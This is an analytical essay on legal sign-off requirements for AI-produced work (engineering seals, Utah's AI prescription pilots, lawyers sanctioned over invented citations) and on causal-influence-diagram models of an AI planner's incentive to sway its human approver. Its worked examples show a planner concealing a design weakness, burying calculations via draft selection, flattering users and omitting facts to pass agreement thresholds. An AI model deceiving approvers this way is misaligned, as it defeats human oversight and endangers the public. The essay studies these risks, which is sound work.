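Each US state licenses engineers under its own rules, but the usual test of whether an engineer may seal work is whether she was in "responsible charge" of it. The model law of NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision. In *Responsible Charge*, the National Society of Professional Engineers interprets the definition strictly, holding that the engineer should be active from conception to completion and should either make the engineering decisions herself or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if she had no part in preparing them.

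NSPE's statement is not law, and some state rules leave more room for review. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* lets engineers either make the decisions or review and approve them, while exercising independent control. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists acts that count as evidence of responsible charge, including choosing the method of work, setting quality controls, talking to clients, reviewing calculations and correcting errors. The Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work in its definition. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* also requires engineers to keep records showing that they supervised their subordinates regularly and effectively.

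Suppose an AI system designs the whole footbridge overnight and the engineer first sees the design in the morning. She may not seal the design under NSPE's reading, however carefully she checks it. She would have a better case under California's wording if she reviewed every decision that the regulation reserves for an engineer and could change any of them. Under either, she would be safer if she had set the loads and chosen the method of analysis before the system began, and had kept a record of what she corrected.

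These rules can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Until May 2024, an engineer in North Carolina could exercise responsible charge only over an employee (NC Construction News, *Law*). The state's licensing board then dropped the word "employee" from its rule. An engineer still needs full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, according to the board's account of the change (NCBELS, 2024). But she may now seal work that nobody on her staff drafted, which removes one possible objection to a design that came from an AI system.

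The seal is also only part of the requirement. CSI (2024), an association concerned with construction documents, points out that state laws typically require a seal only on certain documents, but require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of all work that counts as practising engineering, at every stage of a project. A firm that let an AI system choose the structural form of a bridge, with no engineer involved until the final drawings, could therefore break the law long before any document needed a seal. This part of the law is harder to enforce, because a permit officer can see that a seal is missing but has no easy way to tell who was in charge of an early sketch.

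### Prescriptions and Utah's pilot

A pharmacist in the United States may dispense a prescription drug only if a licensed practitioner has ordered it. Federal law determines which drugs need a prescription, and state law determines who may write one. A doctor who prescribes carelessly could be sued for malpractice and lose her licence.

Utah has relaxed this requirement for Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration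 (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system compares the details with the records of Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, it refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of about 190 drugs included antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners.

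The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later changed the first threshold so that each group of medicines moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. Physicians can stop a mistaken renewal before it reaches the pharmacy only in phase one. In phase two, the patient may already be taking the pills when a physician notices the mistake.

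A doctor's name stays on the renewal in every phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each prescription is issued under the licence of an overseeing physician and that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". In the agreement, however, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce specified rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, provided that the physician relies on the AI and does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. An injured patient can still sue, and the company must insure against such claims or cover them itself. But a doctor named on renewals she has never read has less reason to fear for her licence than she would without the agreement.

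Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, when the pilot was in phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information (such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*), and a second physician then looked at the case. The first or second physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

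For every 1,000 requests, these rates work out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI refers the case, physician thinks this appropriate | 193 |
| AI refers the case, physician thinks this too cautious | 87 |

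The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because second physicians reviewed the cases in which the first had doubts but apparently not the 655 in which the first agreed. A second opinion could therefore only raise the rate. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. But a request for more information does not mean that the renewal would have harmed anyone. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks.

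About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Since a physician was still approving every renewal, the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence about how the AI would perform without that review.

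The Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the board urged the state to suspend the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one, which was true but did not address the concern about later phases. The state continued the pilot, removed two drugs from the list and set up a working group with the board.

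In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 weekly afterward, and then at least 10% each month. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the company's chief executive acknowledged that each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. This time the licensing board met the company beforehand and chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

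Utah can waive only state rules. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber under federal law if the state had authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill would remove a federal obstacle, but it would not by itself make AI a prescriber in any state. It does not settle who would be accountable to an injured patient in the doctor's place.

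### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Courts have more experience than medical boards with people signing work that an AI system produced. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every written motion. A court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and believes that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the paper's claims. The rule does not restrict the tools she may use to write it.

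In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, which produced several invented court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without checking the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and when the judge ordered LoDuca to supply copies, the two lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held the lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they filed.

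Other courts have punished people who signed without doing the research. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming found that eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist. The judge imposed a $3,000 fine on the lawyer who had used the AI tool and removed him from the case. Two colleagues who had signed without checking each received a $1,000 fine. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

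Rule 11 gave the judges someone to punish, but it did not keep the false citations out of court. A court clerk accepts a signed motion without checking whether the cases it cites exist. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers found the problem because they had a reason to look up every case cited against their client, but a footbridge design usually has no opponent who will check its calculations.

### Other laws that require a human decision

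Some laws name a particular officer whose approval they require, while others require only that a human being take part.

| Law | What it blocks | Whose approval it requires | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines directive | Releasing a batch of medicine for sale | A Qualified Person, who certifies that the maker produced and tested the batch as the law requires | The Qualified Person, whom the authorities can suspend, as well as the manufacturer |
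| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Filing a public company's annual or quarterly report without certification | The chief executive and the chief financial officer | Both officers, who face up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Supplying a high-risk AI system that people cannot effectively oversee | Nobody's for most individual decisions, though two people must usually confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | The companies that supply and use the system |
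| California's law of September 2026 | Firing a worker on the decision of AI alone | A person acting for the employer | The employer |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mostly a rule about design. It requires that a system's overseers be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, but it does not usually require them to approve each decision. These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

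California's law leaves more decisions to people than Article 14 does, but an employer can comply more easily than a drug manufacturer can. A Qualified Person has specific training and certifies specific facts about a batch, whereas a manager who agrees with an AI system's recommendation to fire someone has taken part in the decision, even if they would have struggled to reach it alone.

### Whether these rules confine AI

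Signature requirements stop an AI system from completing certain acts without human help, so unless someone forges a signature, at least one person has a chance to refuse. For example, an AI system that designs an excellent footbridge cannot get the permit by itself, and one that writes a perfect legal motion cannot represent a client in court.

However, most of these rules let AI do the work that comes before the signature. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop during phase one but that the AI was doing all the work. By the time the doctor saw a case, the system had chosen the questions, recorded the answers and recommended a decision. Responsible charge is an exception because it requires the engineer to be involved from an early stage, though regulators may find it hard to tell how much she contributed.

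The rules also cover only some activities and places. Most US states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer from licensing, so a company can often develop a machine without a state-licensed engineer. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that about 40 states have laws on how far health providers may use AI in clinical care. Utah needed only an agreement between two state offices and a company to suspend part of its rules, and it was studying about 40 more proposals. Its slides for the licensing board include, as one long-term option, a physician's licence for AI systems themselves, after training that the FDA would evaluate and a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. Companies can also lobby for such changes, as Uber did after Austin's voters kept fingerprint checks for its drivers.

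A signature requirement also identifies the person an outcome-steering planner needs to convince. An author who submits a paper to a conference usually doesn't know who will review it, but a company's chief executive and chief financial officer are public figures. A planner steering toward approval of a set of accounts could study their past statements and work out what they tend to question.

If any qualified person may sign, the designer can look for a lenient one. Suppose that each engineer independently has a 90% chance of refusing to seal the same unsafe bridge. A designer who can ask only one engineer has a 10% chance of getting a seal. A designer who can ask ten has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. These numbers are invented, and engineers would agree much more often about an obvious flaw. But the calculation shows why it matters that the engineer must have been in responsible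 charge of the design. An engineer whom the designer finds only after nine refusals has had no part in the design, so she cannot lawfully seal it.

Forging a seal would bypass the engineer. NCEES (2026) describes fraudulent seals and documents as a growing problem that demands attention as technology changes. If a permit office accepts an image of a seal without confirming it with the engineer, anyone with suitable software can fake the engineer's approval.

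The system's developers can make the approval itself their target. To move to a phase with less oversight, Nolla's system must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and never miss a patient who needed immediate referral. Better medical decisions would raise the rate of agreement, but so might case summaries that omit facts that would make a physician hesitate. The test does not distinguish between these two causes unless the physicians can get the omitted facts some other way.

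### Liability and evidence

The main reply to these doubts is that the signer has something to lose. A signer who may lose a career over a bad decision has a reason to refuse that an adviser without legal responsibility does not have. For an engineer who cared only about money, sealing a design would be worthwhile if

fee > p × L

where *p* is the chance that the design fails and a court or licensing board blames her, and *L* is what that would cost her. If her fee is $5,000 and she would lose $1 million, she should refuse whenever she thinks *p* is above 0.5%. Real engineers also care about the people on the bridge, so they should be more careful than this.

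The details of liability change the result of this calculation. If insurance reduces her own loss to $100,000, she will accept a risk of up to 5%. Utah's promise not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber also reduces what they stand to lose, although a malpractice suit could still cost them a great deal. Penalties also deter only people who expect someone to discover the fault. The lawyers in *Mata* risked a fine and public humiliation to save perhaps an hour of looking up cases, which they probably would not have done if they had thought the cases could be false.

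Liability gives a careful signer a reason to ask for evidence. The footbridge engineer can demand the calculations in a form she can repeat, run them through different software, or insist on a load test before the bridge opens. An AI system that needs her seal must either meet these demands or find another engineer. Requiring a signature therefore helps even if the signer knows less about steel than the system, because she may be able to check a result that she could not have produced.

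The evidence is most useful if it comes from a source the AI does not control. The lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions it had cited, and it invented those too. They could have caught the error by checking a legal database. Utah's figures have a milder version of the same weakness. Physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, but they relied on information the AI had gathered, so they might have missed a symptom it had failed to ask about. The physicians who asked for a laboratory result before approving a renewal were asking for evidence that did not depend on the AI's interview.

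## When a planner gains by influencing a person

A planner that needs an engineer's seal can try to get it by giving her better evidence, but giving her less evidence may work just as well. Researchers can find out when influencing her would help the planner by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, which shows a system's choices, what they affect, and what the system is trying to achieve. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that incentives capture some of the forces that shape a system's behaviour, and that researchers can study them without fully understanding how the system works inside.

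### Drawing the footbridge as a diagram

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe diagrams with three kinds of node. A *decision node* is a choice the system makes, and a *utility node* is a quantity it tries to make as large as possible. *Chance nodes* are everything else that matters, such as the weather. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses. Any other arrow means that changing the first thing may change the second. The arrows may not form a loop. Researchers still use this framework, for example to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

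Suppose an AI designer sends the engineer a package of drawings and calculations, and its goal is a working footbridge. The diagram has two routes from its choice to its goal:

- contents of the package → engineer's decision → working footbridge in use
- contents of the package → how well the design performs → working footbridge in use

The engineer's decision is a chance node here because the diagram describes the planner's problem, in which her response is part of the world that the planner's actions affect. The diagram represents her the same way as the steel, much as Callon described fishermen and scallop larvae in the same terms.

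### Useful to influence and possible to influence

Everitt and Ortega's group first asked which variables a system would gain from being able to set at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that these include variables the system cannot affect. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, but that doesn't help predict the program's moves if it cannot make that happen.

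They therefore also required that the system's own decision could affect the variable. Their example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to influence attendance. Illness affects attendance too, but the lecturer can't control who falls ill.

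*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an *instrumental control incentive*. A system has one on a variable if it can change its utility through that variable. A diagram admits the incentive exactly when a path of forward arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to utility. The engineer's decision lies on such a path. A flood does not, because the planner cannot cause or prevent one. The engineer's lunch does not either, even if a very long package makes her late for it, because her lunch has no effect on the bridge.

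"Exactly when" means that no choice of probabilities can create the incentive without such a path, and that at least some choices create it when a path exists. Carey and colleagues prove the second claim by building a case in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the system's utility equals its decision. Real situations may be very different. For example, if the engineer sealed 80% of designs at random without opening the package, the planner would gain nothing by changing what she read.

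### Recommending posts and answering questions

Carey and colleagues apply the test to a social media system that chooses posts to maximize clicks over some period. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The diagram therefore has a path from the system's choice through the user's opinions to the system's utility, so the system can have an incentive to change those opinions. The researchers suggest that a more emotional user might be easier to predict, which would let the system choose posts that the user is more likely to click.

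This can happen even if the system favours no political view. Changing the user's opinions is only a way to get more clicks, and a different objective could remove the incentive to do so.

A system that only answers questions can have the same kind of incentive. Everitt, Ortega and their co-authors consider a system that is rewarded if its answer turns out to be correct. People read the answer and act on it, and their actions affect whether it comes true. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The system could then gain by choosing self-fulfilling answers.

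An AI that only draws footbridges has no such incentive if software scores its drawings, because the engineer's decision doesn't affect the score. If the developers have an expert grade the drawings instead, the score depends on the expert's judgement. The system would then gain from anything that made the expert grade it more highly, including a drawing that merely looked careful. A system can therefore have an incentive to influence a person even if nobody has asked it to get anything built.

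### Three ways to improve the odds

Suppose the planner's design has a weakness, and the bridge would work with probability 0.80 if built. The engineer finds the calculations hard to follow and would seal the design with probability 0.60. For simplicity, hers is the only approval the bridge needs, and her decision is independent of whether the bridge would work. The chance of success is then 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.48. These numbers are invented. The planner has time to do one more thing before it submits the design.

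| Option | Chance the bridge works | Chance she approves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the design | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Explain it openly, including the weakness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Conceal the weakness | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

A planner that cared only about the chance of success would conceal the weakness, because concealment has the highest number in the last column. It would not need to dislike the engineer or want to deceive her.

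The formal definition gives the same answer. Carey and colleagues compare a system's expected utility under its best choice with what it would get if one variable responded as though the system had chosen differently, while everything else stayed the same:

expected utility if only *X* responds to another choice ≠ expected utility of the best choice

If the two sides differ for some alternative choice, the system has the incentive on *X*. When several choices tie for best, this must hold for each of them. Here the best choice is concealment, with a 0.76 chance of success. If the engineer alone responded as though she had received the open explanation, the chance would be 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, so the planner has an incentive to influence her decision. If only the bridge's performance changed, as though the planner had improved the design, the chance would be 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The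 planner therefore also has an incentive to affect the bridge's performance, but it can't get both that benefit and the benefit of concealment with one action.

Now suppose that the engineer might discover the concealed weakness, and would then reject the design. If she discovers it with probability *q*, concealment succeeds with probability 0.76 × (1 − *q*). Openness is better when

0.76 × (1 − q) < 0.64

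which means when *q* is greater than about 0.16. At a 10% risk of detection, concealment still succeeds 68% of the time and remains the better choice. At 20% it succeeds 61% of the time, and the planner should explain the weakness.

The threshold depends on what else the planner can do and what it stands to lose. If the planner had time both to improve the design and to explain it openly, it would succeed with probability 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72, and openness would be the better choice once the risk of detection passed about 5%. If detection also meant losing future work worth half as much as this bridge, the original threshold would fall from 16% to about 10%. In each case the choice depends on the planner's own estimate of the risk, so a planner that wrongly thought the engineer never read appendices would conceal the weakness however carefully she read them.

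In the example, a bridge that fails in use also counts as no worse than one that nobody builds. The probability of building a bridge that fails is 19% with concealment (0.95 × 0.20), 16% with open explanation and 6% with an improved design. If such a failure were twice as bad as a success was good, concealment would be worth 0.38, open explanation 0.32 and improving the design 0.42, so the planner would improve the design. A planner whose objective counts the harm from a bad bridge can therefore have good reason to improve the design instead of influencing the engineer.

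The assumption of independence favours concealment too. It implies that the engineer turns down good designs as often as bad ones, but explaining a weakness is meant to help her tell them apart. If she refused only the 20% of designs that would have failed, open explanation would succeed with probability 0.80 instead of 0.64, and would beat concealment at 0.76 even with no risk of detection. She might also suggest a repair, and if that raised the bridge's chance of working above 0.95, open explanation would beat concealment for that reason alone.

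### Why an incentive may not lead to action

A path in a diagram shows only that influencing someone could benefit the planner. *Agent Incentives* cautions that the diagram does not show how strong one incentive is relative to another. An arrow from lobbying to legislation would look the same whether the lobbying changed a bill's chances by 0.05 percentage points, roughly what Kang estimated for energy policy, or by 50 points.

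*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a small model in which an AI adviser's best choice depends on the parameter values. In each round, the adviser can give its user the most helpful answer or a flattering one that makes the user more dependent. Flattery gets the adviser a little less approval now, but a dependent user gives more approval to the same answers later. The adviser never gains from flattery if dependent users give no extra approval, but if flattery loses no approval now, the adviser gains from it even when it gives the future very little weight.

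Between these extremes, the result depends on how much weight the adviser gives to later rounds. The model measures influence on a scale where 1 is as much control as the system would have by acting directly. If each round counts 60% as much as the one before, the adviser stops building influence at about 0.33. If each counts 90% as much, it stops at about 0.89. The model is deliberately simple, so these figures don't predict how dependent real users would become. But they show that lengthening the period over which a system is trying to win approval can turn a weak incentive into a strong one without adding an arrow to the diagram. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) similarly argues that whether an AI complies with people who have the power to override it or influences them depends on how much the AI would lose by each.

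A system must also know about an option before it can choose it. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes the system is capable enough to do what helps it reach its goals. A planner that always fills in the same template cannot bury a calculation, and one that has never worked out who reads the summary may be able to bury it but not know that doing so would help.

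Training also affects what a system does. Developers may have taught a system to report every adverse result, and it may keep doing so even when concealment would succeed more often. Another may have learned to flatter people because graders liked it, and may continue even with an engineer who finds flattery annoying. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related point that an incentive has no effect on behaviour if it does not enter the system's decision problem, however its designers describe it. Finding out what trained systems do requires experiments.

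The absence of a path is stronger evidence because it rules the incentive out, but only if the diagram is right. Designers can leave out a connection they don't know about. Everitt and Ortega's paper mentions that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which could in principle let an AI player change its own score. A more ordinary mistake would be to assume that software alone scores the drawings when an employee also reviews unusual scores.

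Removing one variable from the objective may also achieve little if another variable is a *proxy* for it, meaning the two usually change together. Suppose the developers stop rewarding the planner for the engineer's approval but still reward it for starting construction early. Construction cannot start without her approval, so the planner would still have nearly the same reasons to influence her.

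### Incentive and intention

An incentive depends on what a system could gain from its best available choices, while an *intention* concerns why it made the choice it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that a system intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

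The same test applies to a planner that conceals the weakness, which succeeds with probability 0.76. If the improved design had the same 0.95 chance of approval, the planner would succeed with probability 0.86 by improving the design and would have no reason to conceal anything. It therefore concealed the weakness to get the engineer's approval. Concealment might also make the package twelve pages shorter, but making the improved design's package equally short would not make that design a better choice, so the planner did not conceal the weakness to shorten the package.

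Ward and colleagues prove that a system can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility, the same condition as for the incentive. But intention also depends on what the system believes. They describe a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend to kill the pedestrian, even though he wanted his uncle dead. Similarly, a planner might put a calculation in an appendix because it believes appendices go straight to an archive. The engineer may approve the bridge because she missed the calculation, but the planner did not put it there to influence her.

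Since people can't easily read a system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also propose testing its behaviour by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. They apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many positions did change its route.

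The test is harder to apply to a language model. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm. A fair test has to guarantee the outcome without changing what the system knows or how it weighs its goals. Telling a planner that the engineer will approve anything might also fail if the planner took it to mean that nobody cares about the bridge's quality.

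### Honest and dishonest influence along the same path

Even a reliable test of intention would not show whether the influence was honest. Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender whose user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. The recommender has this information and can offer a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that matches their preference or is addictive. The recommender scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

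The recommender can get a perfect score by always offering what the user prefers or by always offering the addictive video. Both policies work through the same arrow in the diagram, from the video to the user's decision to watch, and under both the recommender intends the user to watch. The diagram and the intention are therefore the same for a helpful recommender and a manipulative one.

Open explanation and concealment also follow the same path through the engineer's decision. Adding a node for her beliefs about the bridge would not distinguish them, because both work by affecting those beliefs. They differ in whether her beliefs become more accurate, which depends on what the planner told her and what was true.

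Ward and colleagues also imagine a user whom addictive videos do not tempt, which suggests a way to tell the two kinds of influence apart. A recommender that offered what this user preferred would still get a perfect score, while one that offered addictive videos would score zero. The footbridge equivalent is an engineer who reads every page and always recognises the weakness. Explaining the weakness openly would still succeed with probability 0.64, but concealing it would never succeed. If a planner that had been concealing the weakness switched to explaining it when faced with this engineer, its earlier choice had relied on the other engineer missing something. To apply this test, someone must specify which mistakes the imaginary engineer no longer makes, since an engineer who reads every page might still give in to a false deadline.

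## Whether technical skill requires a model of other people

A planner that buries a calculation where the engineer will not look needs some idea of where she looks. The argument that great technical skill brings such knowledge with it, along with the power to use it, has four steps:

1. Technical work succeeds only if other people approve it, build it or use it.
2. To choose well among designs and ways of presenting them, a system must therefore predict what those people will do.
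3. A system that can predict approval can search for whatever wins it.
4. Technical excellence therefore brings the means of influencing people.

Step 1 holds for a bridge, but not for everything technical. The rules of chess determine whether a program has won. The correctness of a proof doesn't depend on what mathematicians think if the proof is in a formal language that software can check line by line. The argument also moves from technical success to excellence, which could mean technical quality alone. It therefore applies mainly to systems that people want for their results in the world. That still covers a lot, because most clients want the finished result, such as a bridge, rather than only the drawings for it.

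### How much a system has to know about a person

Step 2 is easy to accept because "predict" can mean so little. It helps to separate four grades of model:

| Grade | What the system has to go on | What it might do for the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about anyone's decisions | Minimise the weight of steel for a given load |
| Written requirement | A rule that stands in for the person | Keep the ramp no steeper than 1 in 20 |
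| Statistical pattern | What tends to get accepted | Put drainage first, because such packages pass more often |
| Individual | What one person believes, wants and worries about | Answer this officer's question about ice before she asks it |

A gate requires a certain grade if sound work would often fail there with a lower one. By this test, a building code requires only knowing the written requirement, though if an officer has some discretion, it may help to know how she and her colleagues have decided similar cases.

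An author rarely knows who will review a paper, so preparing for peer review usually means knowing what reviewers in the field tend to expect, such as a comparison with earlier methods. Even if the author knew these expectations perfectly, the outcome would still depend a lot on chance, because reviewers so often disagree about the same paper.

Knowing how investors generally behave may be enough to get a meeting with one. But if one investor is putting up most of the money, the two sides have to negotiate the amount, the share of ownership and the conditions. That investor's own history, such as losing money on a bridge company five years ago, then matters a great deal.

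Dealing with a hostile regulator also requires a model of that particular person, because someone looking for a reason to refuse can find one that never came up in earlier cases. A right of appeal can reduce this need. If the regulator has to give written reasons, and a court will overturn any that the statute does not support, the applicant can prepare for the court's reading of the statute and worry less about the regulator's temperament. How much an AI system needs to know about people therefore depends partly on the legal process for approval.

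Most technical approvals seem to need no more than a requirement or a pattern, so step 2 is true only in a weak sense. But a pattern is enough for step 3.

### Choosing among twenty drafts

Suppose a system writes twenty versions of the report on the footbridge, all describing the same design. They differ in the order of the sections, the length of the summary and where the sway calculation appears. A second program, trained on old reports and records of which ones engineers approved, predicts each draft's chance of approval. The system submits the draft with the highest predicted chance.

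The first program writes reports, and the second recognises reports that resemble past successes. Neither has any separate skill at persuasion, yet the engineer receives a document that the system selected for its effect on her.

The size of the effect depends on the number of drafts and the quality of the predictions. Suppose the engineer's true chance of approving a draft varies across drafts in a bell curve, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The table gives her average chance of approving the selected draft, first with perfect predictions and then with predictions that have a 0.5 correlation with the true chances. All the numbers are invented.

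| Drafts written | Perfect predictions | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Even the poor predictor helps, and most of the gain comes from the first few drafts.

This would be harmless if the drafts differed only in clarity. Suppose instead that three of the twenty happen to put the sway calculation deep in an appendix, and that the engineer has, on average, a 0.75 chance of approving each of those three. If its predictions were perfect, the system would submit one of the three about 73% of the time, although they make up only 15% of the drafts. The writing program varied the layout, and the other program had learned that engineers approve such layouts more often, even though neither program represents the idea of hiding something.

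Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how hard it will be to keep advanced AI under control, discussed a more general version of this problem in September 2021. Ngo suggested a system that only writes plans for people to look at and does not carry them out. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show. He argued that if it chooses plans that will make people press "approve", it is still steering towards an outcome, namely their approval. He also saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligent system sending a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory and a person reading the system's sequence and retyping it into an email.

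However, the result depends on how the system chooses among its drafts. If it wrote twenty and submitted the one in which an independent checker found the fewest errors, it would have no special tendency to bury the sway. Developers can also leave out the search, so step 3 is possible but not inevitable. But once a program can predict approval, adding the search takes very little work, because the program only has to write several drafts, score them by predicted approval and keep the best.

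### Whether skill with steel brings skill with people

Step 4 would be more worrying if becoming superb at engineering required a system to become good at understanding people. Ngo thought a system could learn to prove theorems far better than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky considered this plausible for proofs that a machine can check. He imagined a system that memorised a huge number of fairly shallow patterns and combined them with a deep search.

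Yudkowsky expected science to be harder to separate from the rest of the world. Ngo guessed that this was partly because people have to understand and judge a scientific answer. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a factor, and added that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to devise experiments, which means planning actions for their consequences.

As a hard case, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI could be good only at designing molecular machines, without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default." He compared it to training a system to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue cars it has never seen because both require the same skills. He also gave the example of human evolution. Our ancestors benefited from chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the brains that evolved as a result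 later enabled humans to build nuclear power plants, even though that ability had never helped our ancestors survive.

Ngo drew a different lesson from evolution. Human brains had much practice at dealing with other humans and hardly any at science, whereas developers can train an AI mostly on science. He proposed comparing the extra reward a system would get in training from starting to model people with the extra reward from getting better at engineering. If modeling people adds little reward, training should produce little social skill. Yudkowsky did not accept this measure, arguing that an ability can arise without being rewarded, as the human ability to build nuclear power plants did.

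In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo pointed out that narrow systems had mastered chess, Go and protein structure prediction, although people had expected these problems to require much more general abilities. He expected the trend to continue through theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky replied that he could accept an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but that designing molecular machines was a different order of problem. Another commenter, Beth Barnes, thought that predicting the world and influencing it might be more alike than living in a chimpanzee troop and doing science are.

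The car analogy assumes part of what it is meant to show. A car's colour doesn't affect how to drive it, but people differ from steel in ways that matter a great deal. Practice with steel would not reveal that a certain engineer skips appendices. A very general planner might learn this quickly, but only after it had some evidence.

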